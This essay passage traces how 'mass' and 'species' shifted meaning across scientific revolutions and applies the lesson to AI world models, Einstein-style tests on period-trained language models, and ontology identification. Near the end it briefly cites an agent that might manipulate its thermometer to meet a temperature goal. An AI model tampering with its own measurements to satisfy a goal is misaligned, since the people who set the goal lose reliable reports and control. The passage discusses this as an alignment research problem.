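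Nothing in the special theory of relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, has all of these properties. The theory offers two main candidates. A body's rest mass, *m*, is the mass that an observer travelling with it would measure. Its relativistic mass, *M*, grows with its speed *v*, and equals its total energy divided by the square of the speed of light, *c*:

M = γm, where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

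Take an electron moving at 0.8 of the speed of light. Then v²/c² is 0.64, and γ is 1/√0.36, or about 1.67. The electron's rest mass is 9.11 × 10⁻³¹ kg and its relativistic mass is 15.2 × 10⁻³¹ kg. Its momentum is:

Newton: mv = 2.18 × 10⁻²² kg m/s

Einstein: γmv = 3.64 × 10⁻²² kg m/s

Newton's figure for the electron's momentum is 40% too low. The relativistic mass gives the right momentum, but no single number measures how hard the electron is to accelerate, because in relativity the force needed depends on the direction of the push. A sideways push must be γ = 1.67 times as strong as Newton's law predicts, and a push along the line of motion must be γ³ = 4.63 times as strong.

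The deuteron shows a different failure. It is the nucleus of heavy hydrogen, and consists of one proton and one neutron. In atomic mass units:

proton + neutron = 1.007276 + 1.008665 = 2.015941

deuteron = 2.013553

difference = 0.002388, or 0.12%

A separate proton and neutron have more mass in total than the deuteron they form, even though none of these particles is moving fast enough for its speed to matter. When the proton and neutron combine, they release 2.2 million electronvolts of energy, mostly as a gamma ray, and the missing mass is that energy divided by c². Pulling the deuteron apart again would take the same amount of energy. Someone who assumes that masses simply add up gets the deuteron's mass nearly right, but gets zero if they then calculate the binding energy from the difference in mass. A gram of protons and neutrons combining in this way would release about as much energy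 as 25 tonnes of TNT.

| Property of Newton's mass | Rest mass | Relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every observer | Yes | No |
| Gives momentum when multiplied by velocity | No | Yes |
| Gives force when multiplied by acceleration | No | Only for a sideways push |
| Total stays the same when bodies join | No | Yes, counting the energy that leaves |

### What Newton's word referred to

Thomas Kuhn used mass as an example of incommensurability, his thesis that the terms of rival theories may lack exact translations into one another. Physicists say that Newton's mechanics is a limiting case of Einstein's, because Einstein's equations turn into Newton's at low speeds. Kuhn thought this derivation spurious. *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change* (Rivadulla, 2004) explains that Kuhn held the derived equations still concern Einstein's mass, which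 is convertible with energy, while Newton's mass is conserved. On this view, the two concepts differ even at speeds where people measure them in the same way.

Newton believed that momentum is mass times velocity and that mass is the same for every observer. Relativistic mass satisfies only the first belief and rest mass only the second, and no quantity satisfies both. The philosopher Hartry Field argued in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973) that there is no fact of the matter about which belief was false, because nothing Newton said or did favours one quantity over the other. In Field's terms, Newton's "mass" partially denoted each quantity and fully denoted neither.

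Field could then count a statement of Newton's as true if it is true on both readings of "mass", and false if it is false on both. "The Earth has more mass than the Moon", for example, is true. Newton's two beliefs are false taken together, because each reading makes one of them false, but neither is true or false by itself. This account lets us credit Newtonian physicists with most of what they knew without assuming that their concept of mass was sound.

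John Earman and Arthur Fine replied in *Against Indeterminacy* (1977). In a passage Rivadulla quotes, they find strong evidence that Newton's "mass" denoted the same thing as the relativistic term "proper mass" (rest mass). An argument by the physicists Edwin Taylor and John Wheeler supports this conclusion. They argue that the factor γ belongs with velocity, not mass, because it comes from the difference between the laboratory's clock and a clock that travels with the electron. Yang (2021) uses this argument against Kuhn in *Do Kuhn's Cases of the Theory-Change from Newtonian to Einsteinian Physics Support...*.

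In one second of laboratory time, the electron covers 2.40 × 10⁸ metres, while a clock travelling with it advances only 0.6 seconds. Dividing the laboratory's distance by the electron's own time gives 4.00 × 10⁸ metres per second, which exceeds the speed of light only because it mixes one observer's distance with another's time. Multiplying this figure by the electron's rest mass gives 3.64 × 10⁻²² kg m/s, which is the correct momentum. So rest mass can satisfy both of Newton's beliefs, provided that "velocity" means distance divided by the moving body's own time.

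This argument gives "mass" a definite reference but raises the same problem for "velocity". Newton thought that time passed at the same rate for everyone, so he had no reason to distinguish the two kinds of velocity, and Field could ask which of them "velocity" denoted. Earman and Fine still seem to have the better case about mass, since Newton conceived of it as something a body has in itself. But rest mass is not additive, and additivity is one of the properties in the table that Field's two beliefs leave out. The deuteron's rest mass, for example, is not the sum of the rest masses of its parts. Rivadulla answers Kuhn by pointing out that rest mass is the same for all observers, but Kuhn had also said that Newtonian mass is conserved, and rest mass is not.

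Yang proposes that both of the later quantities belong to a single object, the energy-momentum four-vector, which combines a body's energy with its momentum in each of the three directions of space. In units where *c* and the electron's rest mass are both 1, the energy *E* of our electron is 5/3 and its momentum *p* is 4/3. Then:

m² = E² − p² = 25/9 − 16/9 = 1

The energy is the relativistic mass, and the combination on the right gives the rest mass. This explains neatly how the two are related, but it is less convincing as an account of what Newton was referring to, because his mass was a single number and the four-momentum has four components.

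Norton (2010) defends continuity quite differently in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*. If someone weighs a bag of 5-gram coins and gets 51 grams, we conclude that there are ten coins, because there can't be 10.2. Norton thinks that a word can likewise keep referring to the same thing despite errors in the theory, as long as no close alternative fits better. Newton and Einstein assign the Moon the same mass, up to differences that people could scarcely measure, so Norton concludes that they mean the same property of the Moon. But "mass" has two close candidates, rest mass and relativistic mass. The Moon moves slowly enough that the two are almost equal, so agreement about the Moon can't show which one Newton meant.

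### Why physicists dropped relativistic mass

For much of the twentieth century, physicists used "mass" in both senses. The Russian physicist Lev Okun campaigned against this. In *The Concept of Mass* (1989), he wrote that relativity has only one mass, which does not vary with velocity, and called it "the Newtonian mass". In a later paper, he suggested that earlier physicists had promoted relativistic mass because they wanted mass to remain a measure of inertia and to add up across particles.

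Okun's side has good arguments. Relativistic mass is energy divided by a constant, so physicists already had a word for it. The term also suggests that something inside a body changes as the body speeds up, when the change depends only on who is measuring. Einstein advised against it in a 1948 letter, saying that nobody could define it clearly, and recommended speaking of rest mass, momentum and energy.

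Relativistic mass still has defenders. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, argues that if mass means resistance to acceleration, then mass increases with speed, because a particle becomes harder to accelerate as it approaches the speed of light. The resistance does increase, but by different amounts in different directions, which is why physicists once also spoke of "longitudinal" and "transverse" mass, terms that few people defend now.

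Okun's usage has largely prevailed. *On the concept of mass in relativity* (Brown, 2007) reports that the use of relativistic mass had been declining for about fifteen years, partly because of journal articles arguing against it and partly because of the habits of particle physicists. Many physicists now also call rest mass simply "mass". A student may therefore read in an old textbook that mass increases with speed and in a new one that it does not. The two books use "mass" for different quantities but agree about how electrons behave.

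The same ambiguity would affect a program that had to work in Newton's terms. Suppose it estimates a number labelled "mass", multiplies it by the velocity, and is trained to predict the momentum of fast electrons. As with the number labelled "phlogiston lost", there will be leakage: the program will learn to enter 15.2 × 10⁻³¹ kg for our electron. A physicist who corrects the entry to the textbook value, 9.11 × 10⁻³¹ kg, will make the prediction 40% too low, because the program's "mass" is a different quantity from the physicist's, though both are legitimate uses of the word.

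### When the old concept is safe

Newton's concept of mass is still the right one for most purposes, because at low speeds his formula underestimates momentum by a fraction of about v²/2c², which is usually tiny.

| Moving body | Speed | Error in Newton's momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 250 m/s | 0.00000000003% |
| Earth in its orbit | 30 km/s | 0.0000005% |
| Electron in an old television tube | 0.3 of light speed | 5% |
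| Electron in the example above | 0.8 of light speed | 40% |

An engineer who can tolerate a 1% error in momentum can use Newton's formula up to about 14% of the speed of light. The engineer needs to measure only speed to apply this rule, but the rule comes from relativity. Newton's equations contain no limit on speed, so someone who knew only those equations would have had no reason to suspect one. In the early 1900s, the German physicist Walter Kaufmann deflected fast electrons from radium and found that they behaved as if their mass grew with speed. Before such experiments, physicists had grounds to trust Newton's concept of mass only as far as anyone had tested it.

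The deuteron complicates the rule because its speed doesn't indicate whether the error matters. That depends on the question someone wants to answer. An error of 0.12% is harmless when working out how much heavy hydrogen weighs, but far too large when working out how much energy fusion releases. In chemical reactions, the change in mass was too small for chemists to notice. When Lavoisier's contemporaries turned 200.6 g of mercury into red calx, the escaping heat carried away about a billionth of a gram.

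Someone without a better theory to show where an old concept fails is in the same position as the people who tested caloric by mixing hot and cold water. The only way to find the concept's limits is to compare its predictions with measurements made under unfamiliar conditions.

### From fixed kinds to lineages

"Species" changed more deeply than "mass", because the principle for deciding what belongs to a species changed. Carl Linnaeus, the Swedish botanist whose two-part Latin names biologists still use, believed for most of his career that each species had been fixed since the creation. A plant belonged to a species because it had the right features. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin argued that species descend from one another and change over time. Membership then depends on ancestry, so a tiger born white and without stripes is still a tiger because its parents were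 tigers.

Darwin also concluded that no sharp line separates a species from a mere variety, because every species would have begun as a variety of another. This left biologists without a rule for deciding where one species ends and the next begins. Ernst Mayr, a German-American ornithologist, supplied the best-known rule in 1942. He defined a species as a group of natural populations that interbreed, or could do so, and that do not interbreed with other such groups. The rule makes sense because populations that exchange genes tend to evolve together and can drift apart when they don't.

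Mayr's rule fails in a large part of the living world. Bdelloid rotifers are microscopic freshwater animals, and biologists have named several hundred species of them without ever finding a male. If they do not mate, the rule cannot sort them into species. Many oaks that botanists regard as separate species exchange genes, as do wolves and coyotes. Treating each pair as a single species would ignore differences that persist despite the interbreeding. Palaeontologists cannot observe whether extinct organisms interbred. They also study lineages that changed gradually over a million years, in which every generation could have bred with the one before it but perhaps not with its distant ancestors.

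The words "or could do so" are hard to apply even to ordinary mammals. Two populations on different sides of a desert may never meet, and breeding in a zoo is often a poor guide to what they would do in the wild.

### Is there one concept to find?

The biologist Michael Ghiselin proposed in 1974 that the search for defining features rested on a mistake, and the philosopher David Hull developed the idea. They argued that a species is an individual in the way a nation or a family firm is. It begins at some time and place, changes, and ends. On this view, "tiger" is more like a proper name than a description, and each tiger is a part of the species rather than an example of it.

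On Ghiselin and Hull's view, extinction is final as a matter of logic, which matters for conservation. A bird that evolved somewhere else and looked exactly like a dodo would not be a dodo, because it would have the wrong ancestors. Gold is different because it is a kind of substance. If every atom of it disappeared and stars later produced more, there would be gold again.

Philip Kitcher disagreed in 1984. He pointed to an all-female species of whiptail lizard that originated when two other species crossed. If it died out and the same cross produced it again, many biologists might want to say that the species had come back. Kitcher concluded that biologists need several concepts of species because they have several legitimate interests. A biologist who reconstructs evolutionary history wants groups that share a single origin, while someone who studies how lizards work may care more about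 their genetic and bodily structure.

John Dupré went further and defended a view he called promiscuous realism, that there are many equally real ways to sort living things, including those of cooks and gardeners. Marc Ereshefsky accepted that there are several kinds of species but thought using one word for all of them did harm. In a 1992 paper he proposed replacing "species" with separate terms, such as "biospecies" for groups that interbreed and "phylospecies" for groups with a common ancestry.

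Kevin de Queiroz, a zoologist, tried to show that the dispute was smaller than it looked. He argued that nearly all biologists agree that a species is a population lineage evolving separately from others, but disagree about what counts as evidence of separation. As two lineages separate, they may come to look different, become unable to interbreed and adapt to different habitats. These changes happen at different times and in no fixed order. Biologists who insist on different criteria will therefore agree about lineages that separated long ago and disagree about those that separated recently.

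De Queiroz's proposal explains the pattern of disagreement very well and is probably the best single answer. But it leaves a practical question open, because someone still has to decide how separate two lineages must be to count as different species. Ereshefsky's proposal would have made the ambiguity visible, much as the terms "rest mass" and "relativistic mass" did for mass. Biologists mostly did not adopt it, so a reader who sees the word "species" usually has to find out which criterion the writer applied.

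### Counting species

The number of species biologists count depends heavily on the criterion they use. Many now use a phylogenetic concept, which defines a species as the smallest group that shares a common ancestry and can be distinguished by some inherited feature. *The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies* (Agapow et al., 2004) compares cases in which biologists had classified the same organisms under a phylogenetic concept and under another concept. The phylogenetic surveys contained 48% more species, with smaller populations and ranges.

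Much of the shrinkage follows directly from counting more species. If 100 species become 148 and divide the same territory without overlap, the average range falls by about a third, even if no animal moves or dies. The 48% figure may also overstate the effect for living things in general, because the comparison could include only groups with two classifications, and biologists are more likely to reclassify a group when they suspect that the old classification lumped too much together.

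Birds are a useful check because people have studied them so thoroughly. Ornithologists sampled 200 of 9,159 conventional species and applied a diagnostic criterion based on the birds' appearance and range. Their result implies about 18,000 species worldwide, with a 95% confidence interval of 15,845 to 20,470. Genetic data on 437 conventional species also suggested a higher count, with an average of 2.4 separate evolutionary units per species. More fieldwork will not settle whether the world has 9,000 or 18,000 bird species, because the two figures rest on different definitions of a species.

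*Implications of Changing Species Definitions for Conservation Purposes* argues that splitting also has a drawback. When biologists promote former subspecies to full species, they lose information about how the groups are related and how far apart they are. A list that gives two barely distinguishable parrots and an ostrich the same rank no longer shows that the parrots are close relatives. The older system could show this by using both species and subspecies.

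### Protecting what the word names

Governments and charities budget for conservation by species. Agapow (2005), in *Species*, calls species the currency of biodiversity and points out that the conservation value of a hybrid or subspecies can depend on its taxonomic rank. A reclassification can therefore change which animals get help.

The giraffe is a recent example. Zoologists long recognised one species with several subspecies, and in 2016 the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which publishes the Red List of threatened species, classed that species as vulnerable. Genetic studies then indicated that giraffes belong to several lineages that have exchanged few genes for a very long time, and in August 2025 the IUCN recognised four species. The Giraffe Conservation Foundation estimated that year's populations at about 69,000 southern giraffes, 44,000 Masai, 21,000 reticulated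 and 7,000 northern.

A single total for all giraffes would obscure the loss of a species, since a 10% increase in southern giraffes would almost make up for the death of every northern giraffe. But conservationists could see the danger before the new classification. The IUCN had begun to assess giraffe subspecies separately several years earlier, and classed some of them as critically endangered. Because the old vocabulary already distinguished subspecies, the change mainly affected attention and money, which tend to go to species rather than subspecies.

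It also changed what an ordinary reader can safely infer. Many people learn at school that animals of different species cannot interbreed, but giraffes of different species have produced young together in captivity. A reader who applies Mayr's rule to the accurate announcement of four species will wrongly conclude that they cannot interbreed.

Lawmakers cannot leave the definition of "species" as open as biologists do, because a court may have to decide whether a particular animal is protected. The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 gives the word its own legal meaning, which includes subspecies and, for vertebrates, distinct populations that interbreed. In November 2024, this definition let the US Fish and Wildlife Service propose listing the northern forms of giraffe as endangered, nine months before the IUCN recognised them as a separate species. The Service also proposed protecting southern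 giraffes, which are much more numerous, because inspectors would struggle to tell their skins and bones from those of the rarer kinds.

The member states of CITES, the international treaty on wildlife trade, adopt a standard reference work for many of the names on its lists, and each name has the meaning given in that work until they adopt another. If biologists split a species in the meantime, the split has no immediate legal effect. The member states have also listed some large groups whole, including all primates, so a newly separated monkey species is protected from the start. Both methods make the law predictable, but an adopted reference work can fall years behind what biologists know.

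Redefinition can also remove protection. The coastal California gnatcatcher, a small grey songbird, lives on land that is valuable for housing, and US law protects it as a subspecies. In 2014 property owners and developers petitioned the government to delist it, arguing that genetic evidence showed it was not a distinct subspecies. The Fish and Wildlife Service rejected the petition in 2016. A change in classification would have been enough to remove the protection, whether or not the birds were safe.

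When biologists split or merge a protected species, the text of the law often doesn't settle what it should now protect. If legislators wanted to preserve separate lineages, protection should follow the new boundaries, but if they wanted people to go on seeing giraffes in the wild, the old boundary might do. Someone has to ask what the word was meant to achieve. The same is true when people give an AI system a goal in terms that its world model has since divided differently. Courts and agencies can at least see that biologists have redrawn a species, because biologists publish their revisions and debate them publicly.

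## How far the historical cases carry over to AI

Priestley and Lavoisier disagreed about air, but they could dine together, read each other's books and repeat each other's experiments. People may have less in common with an AI system whose world model divides things differently. The historical cases show that old concepts can hinder the pursuit of knowledge. Whether this also holds for AI depends on how the concepts hindered scientists, and on whether that had to do with the scientists being human.

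### Translating a theory and learning it

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared way of doing science, until anomalies pile up and they lose confidence in it. They then adopt another paradigm that is incommensurable with the first, meaning that the two have no common measure. Kuhn took the word from geometry, where the side and the diagonal of a square have no common unit of length. Solanki (2022), in *Are Physical Theories Incommensurable?*, separates the early incommensurability thesis into claims about standards, observation and meaning.

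The claim about standards is that each paradigm supplies its own. Descartes explained gravity by whirlpools of fine matter that push the planets inwards. Newton offered no mechanism, but his theory predicted better, and once it was accepted, physicists stopped asking for a mechanism. Something similar could happen with AI. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* that the best-known AI contributions to physics used to be explicit equations, but now tend to be accurate predictors without explicit laws, such as the weather model GraphCast. If scientists come to think prediction is enough, they may stop asking for human concepts too.

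A theory can change what its holders see. At sunrise, Tycho Brahe would see the sun climb above a fixed horizon, while Kepler would see the horizon drop away from the sun. But both would have agreed about the time of sunrise, and that kind of agreement is usually enough to test a prediction.

The claim about meaning attracted the most criticism. In 1974, the philosopher Donald Davidson objected that Kuhn described earlier science perfectly well in modern English, which should have been impossible if the old terms had no translation.

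Kuhn answered in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983) by distinguishing translation from language learning. A translator replaces the words of one language with existing words of another, while a learner works out when speakers use a word and may acquire a concept that the home language lacks. So someone can understand a language without being able to translate all of it. Kuhn also narrowed his thesis, arguing that most words keep their meaning through a revolution and that translation problems arise only for small clusters of terms that people have to learn together, such as "phlogiston", "principle" and "element".

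Historians have learned phlogiston chemistry without having a modern word for phlogiston. A modern reader can find out in an afternoon what Stahl's followers meant, and can then guess what they would have said about an unfamiliar experiment. Kitcher's method replaces each use of the word "phlogiston" with whatever it referred to on that occasion. This preserves the chemists' true claims, but Kuhn objected that it makes their reasoning look disjointed, because they thought they were talking about one substance throughout.

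In later papers Kuhn explained why some terms resist translation. He held that two terms for kinds of thing in the same language cannot overlap unless one kind contains the other. Ptolemy's "planet" and Copernicus's "planet" both covered Mars, but only Ptolemy's covered the Sun and the Moon, and only Copernicus's covered the Earth. A historian can use the word in either sense, but has to remember whose sense it is.

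People can therefore understand ideas that can't be translated into their existing vocabulary, and this matters for the design of a human-concept bottleneck. An AI restricted to the terms its readers already have can report only what translates into them. If it may teach new terms first, it can also report what readers are able to learn, and strong chess players have already learned some concepts from the program AlphaZero. Historians usually know the better theory and are learning the worse one, whereas people learning from a superior AI would be moving from the worse theory to the better one, as physics students do every year.

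### Where the comparison breaks down

The historical cases are worth taking seriously mainly because the pattern recurs. Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks, and place calculus and the mathematics of quantum theory in the last group. They list AI discoveries under solutions and equations, and put a question mark under frameworks. They also raise the possibility that AI systems will develop mathematics that they can pass to one another but cannot explain to people. Human attempts to understand it might then only slow progress.

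But in scientific revolutions, scientists could explain their findings to each other. In October 1774, Priestley told Lavoisier about his new gas over dinner in Paris, and Lavoisier could make it himself. Chemists then had years to get used to Lavoisier's system. A developer can replace an AI model within months, and there may be no textbook explaining the old model's concepts, let alone the new one's.

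Language models also differ from rival scientists in a way that makes them easier to understand. They learn from human text, so they start with human concepts, and modern ones are trained on both Priestley and Lavoisier. A language model's world model may still differ from ours, but it has a language in which to explain the difference, unlike a program that has learned a game only by playing against itself. The historical comparison may therefore overstate the difficulty of understanding language models and understate it for other systems.

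The historical cases are also a selected sample, because books about scientific revolutions focus on anomalies that required new concepts rather than similar ones that existing concepts could explain. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus within Newtonian physics by predicting an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury's orbit departed slightly from Newton's predictions. Vulcan does not exist, and explaining Mercury's orbit required general relativity.

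Nobody knows how common each kind of case is. *Geometric Signatures of Conceptual Reorganization* (Ntounis, Schwartzman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that might eventually help. The researchers represent scientific papers as points in a space where similar papers lie close together, remove the papers about one concept, and measure how much the arrangement of the field changes. If the concept reorganised the field, removing it should change the arrangement much more after the concept appeared than before. They tried this on special relativity, Gödel's incompleteness theorems, the Higgs mechanism, deep learning and the attention mechanism used in language models. In four of the five cases, the famous concept had the largest effect of the ten concepts they compared. But they chose cases already regarded as revolutions. To find out how often research needs new concepts, someone would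 have to apply the measure to fields and decades picked at random.

### The Einstein test

Researchers could avoid some of these difficulties by putting an AI in the position of a past scientist. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a language model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This has become known as the Einstein test. A careful version would keep later knowledge out of the training data and let the system request the result of any experiment possible at the time.

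Zahavy (2026), also at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that current language models would fail. The paper distinguishes induction (finding a rule that fits many cases), deduction (working out what a rule implies) and abduction (inventing an explanation for something surprising). Induction could not have produced general relativity, because there was almost no error to correct. Experimenters had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all bodies equally, and the only known anomaly was Mercury's orbit. Einstein instead imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of several objects, the floor reaches them all at once, as if they had fallen. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally equivalent.

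Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly work out the rest of general relativity if it were given the equivalence principle. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had very nearly the right equations but rejected them, because they wrongly believed that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. Correcting this mistake took two years. A program that systematically tried dropping one assumption after another might have corrected it sooner. But Zahavy holds that a system without any simulated experience of falling cannot invent the equivalence principle itself.

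If Zahavy is right, 1911 is a surprisingly late cutoff. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907 and used it again in a 1911 paper, so the model could read it. A 1906 cutoff would better test whether a machine can come up with the principle.

Zahavy makes a good case that nobody could have got general relativity by fitting data. The claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump is weaker, since the box and the falling objects are easy to describe in words. There is also some contrary evidence from mathematics, where an OpenAI model in May 2026 refuted a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT calls this real conceptual progress because the model introduced some new, small-scale abstractions, and adds that it combined ideas already in the literature (quoted in 张, 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, in China's *Science and Technology Daily*).

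*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) considers a version of the test with special relativity and a cutoff of 1905, and reports a similar objection, that language models recombine what they have read, whereas Einstein had to abandon the existing framework. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because the materials for Einstein's change were already in print. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had published the equation for how time changes between moving observers, but treated the result as a mathematical aid. Einstein kept the equation and said that it described time itself, which was an enormous change.

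Shalyt and colleagues think the missing skill is choosing the question. Einstein had to decide which phenomena to explain, so an Einstein test that specifies them leaves out part of his work.

### Language models that have read only old text

Several people have built models of the kind the test requires. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one called talkie in *Introducing talkie*. It was the largest they knew of when they released it, with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They trained it on 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, of mostly English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, using the same design and the same amount of computation.

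The twin did better on standard tests. When Levine and colleagues removed questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930, the gap shrank by about half. They suspect part of the remaining gap comes from bad scans. In a separate experiment, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books.

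They also tested whether models with no knowledge of digital computers could write Python programs after seeing a few examples. The old-text models solved far fewer problems than modern ones, and their correct solutions were all one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the most interesting success, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoding function by changing a plus to a minus. Performance improved slowly as the models got larger. Levine and colleagues propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter or Turing's theory of computation, but report no test yet.

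Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried something closer to the Einstein test. Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on text from before 1900, described observations such as the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), and asked the model to explain them. According to 张, one answer described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But the model mostly failed, and tended to imitate the phrasing of old physics without following the relations between the phenomena. Hla also supplied the accelerating-box thought experiment, which Zahavy considers the hard part. *GPT-1905*, by mhla (Hla's username), describes a later model that extends the cutoff to 1905, but gives no results from a discovery test.

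Later knowledge leaks into these models. An earlier version of talkie could name the American president of 1936 and some of his laws, and the full version contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. 张 reports that it sometimes answers questions about the 1950s correctly. Later text can enter the training data through new prefaces to old books and through library dating errors. Hla writes in the notes on *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that the standard 1900 model "includes some post-1900 data", which is why Hla also made a cleaner one. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the basis for the physics reasoning models, was further trained on physics texts from before 1905, according to its notes. Those texts could include Max Planck's work on quanta, which may have influenced the answer about pulses.

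An even bigger limitation is that the models are weak. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them, along with the paper's own TypewriterLM, on multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (Hla) | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
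| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Hla's 1900 model does no better than guessing on the harder questions. Some of these may assume later knowledge, but a model this weak would probably fail to discover quantum theory whatever concepts it had. Levine and colleagues estimate that enough old text exists to train a model about as good as the original ChatGPT of 2022, which is far behind current systems.

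A model trained on old text also doesn't correspond to a scientist of the cutoff year. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie, when asked about 2026, described steamships linking London and New York in ten days. Fast liners already crossed the Atlantic in about five days in 1930, so the answer probably reflects older books. Most of TypewriterLM's training text comes from the nineteenth century. These collections are also mainly in English, so they leave out much of the physics that Einstein read and wrote in German.

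### Capable models in an older framework

De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, went further back, to astronomy before Copernicus. The study began with a very small model (110 million parameters) trained on general books from which De Bernardis had tried to remove all astronomy. A second version was then trained further on Ptolemy, Aristotle and other authors who placed the Earth at the centre. Each version completed 112 sentences 15 times each, including one about why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. Another language model classified the results.

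The version that had read no ancient astronomy mentioned a moving Earth in 8.3% of its answers, compared with 5.7% for the version that had read it. These mentions are therefore poor evidence that a model can reason its way from Ptolemy to Copernicus. They may come from traces of modern astronomy in the general books. Ptolemy and Aristotle also discuss a moving Earth to reject it, so the idea was already known in the period. In addition, about 94% of the answers were only partly coherent.

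De Bernardis then gave the same ancient texts to Qwen2.5-7B, a much more capable model that already knew modern astronomy. Before this training, about a third of its answers used premodern machinery such as celestial spheres. Afterwards 65% did. Answers that put the Earth at the centre rose from 8.2% to 15.9%, while answers in which the Earth moves fell from 21.4% to 2.7%. De Bernardis shows that the change in framework accounts for most of the rise in Earth-centred answers, because their share within premodern answers stayed at about 24%:

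before: 0.309 × 0.243 = 7.5%

after: 0.654 × 0.235 = 15.4%

The fall in correct answers is more relevant to a human-concept bottleneck. Of the retrained model's answers in modern terms, 67% still said that the Earth moves, compared with 69% before retraining. Among its answers in premodern terms, the share fell from 13% to 2%, and most became noncommittal. So the model seems to have kept its knowledge of astronomy but rarely expressed it in Ptolemy's language. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the definition of a "modern" answer includes talk of planets orbiting the Sun, and the prompts that still drew modern answers may have been unusual.

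Premodern language could still express the truth. One of the retrained model's answers explained the Sun's yearly path by the Earth's motion in good period prose. Even when a model has the words to express its knowledge, its answers may seldom do so.

Another approach is to invent a physics that no model has read about. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one world, force equals mass times velocity, so a cart pushed twice as hard goes twice as fast and stops when the pushing stops. Another world follows Aristotle's mechanics, and a third, "Decay World", has unfamiliar laws in four areas of physics. The models read everyday descriptions of what happens in these worlds, worked out rules, put them in usable form and predicted new cases.

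The models passed 6 of 15 runs in the first world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's and none of 15 in Decay World. In Decay World they nearly always predicted the right direction of change, but often got the amount wrong by reverting to ordinary physics. When Zhang had them review their own work, they missed an earlier error in at least two thirds of the runs that contained one. Here the concepts of our own period seemed to hold capable models back, at least with quantities. More recent models may do better. The models also made these errors by falling back on familiar equations, which is not quite the same as lacking a concept.

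### What would count as evidence

A model trained on old text could fail to discover relativity for many reasons. Mullainathan and colleagues gave an AI model simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, and 张 reports that it produced a different, mistaken law for each system. That model had learned from orbits rather than old text, so the vocabulary of a historical period cannot explain its failure.

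To show that the concepts of 1900 hold a capable reasoner back, researchers would first need a model that could solve the problems good physicists of 1900 could solve. They could then give one copy of the model a few pages that teach a new concept, such as the idea that observers in relative motion disagree about which events are simultaneous, without any of the results that follow from it. They would give a second copy the same number of pages of ordinary physics from 1900. If only the first copy could then predict the momentum of fast electrons, that would be good evidence that lacking the concept had held the second copy back.

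A third copy should receive new measurements described in the old terms. If it did equally well, the problem would have been missing information rather than a missing concept. The experimenters would also have to repeat the tests with larger models. If the gap closed as the models improved, the old concepts would seem to delay progress rather than prevent it, because a good enough reasoner could form the new ones unaided.

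As of September 2026, the models in the work that 张 describes were nowhere near reaching general relativity from clean data. They were too weak, and their data leaked too much later physics, for us to learn much from their failures about whether old concepts held them back. A clear success would be more informative, because it would show that starting with old concepts need not stop a machine from finding better ones.

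Even that would not show that a bottleneck is harmless, because such a model, like the phlogiston chemists, could add to its vocabulary. A more direct test would have one capable model solve problems freely, then solve them again using only an approved vocabulary. Luo and colleagues have already used a filter of roughly this kind to keep modern language out of TypewriterLM's training. It rejects any training answer containing a word that is neither in the historical source passage nor on a short list of common function words. But such a filter checks only words, so a new concept such as "light consists of many independent pulses" would pass with any list from 1900 that included those words.

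## Theory: translating between two world models

Alignment researchers have looked for ways to automate ontology identification, which means finding what in an AI's world model corresponds to a given human concept. A reliable method would make human-concept bottlenecks much less limiting, because a system could use whatever concepts predict best, and people would need human terms only for its goals and reports.

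### Ontological crises

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) introduced the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent replaces its ontology and its goal has no clear meaning in the new one. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new ontology may not include atoms.

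The programmer could instead define the goal by what the agent's sensors show, since the sensors stay the same when the theory changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, because people care about the room and the agent might manipulate the thermometer.

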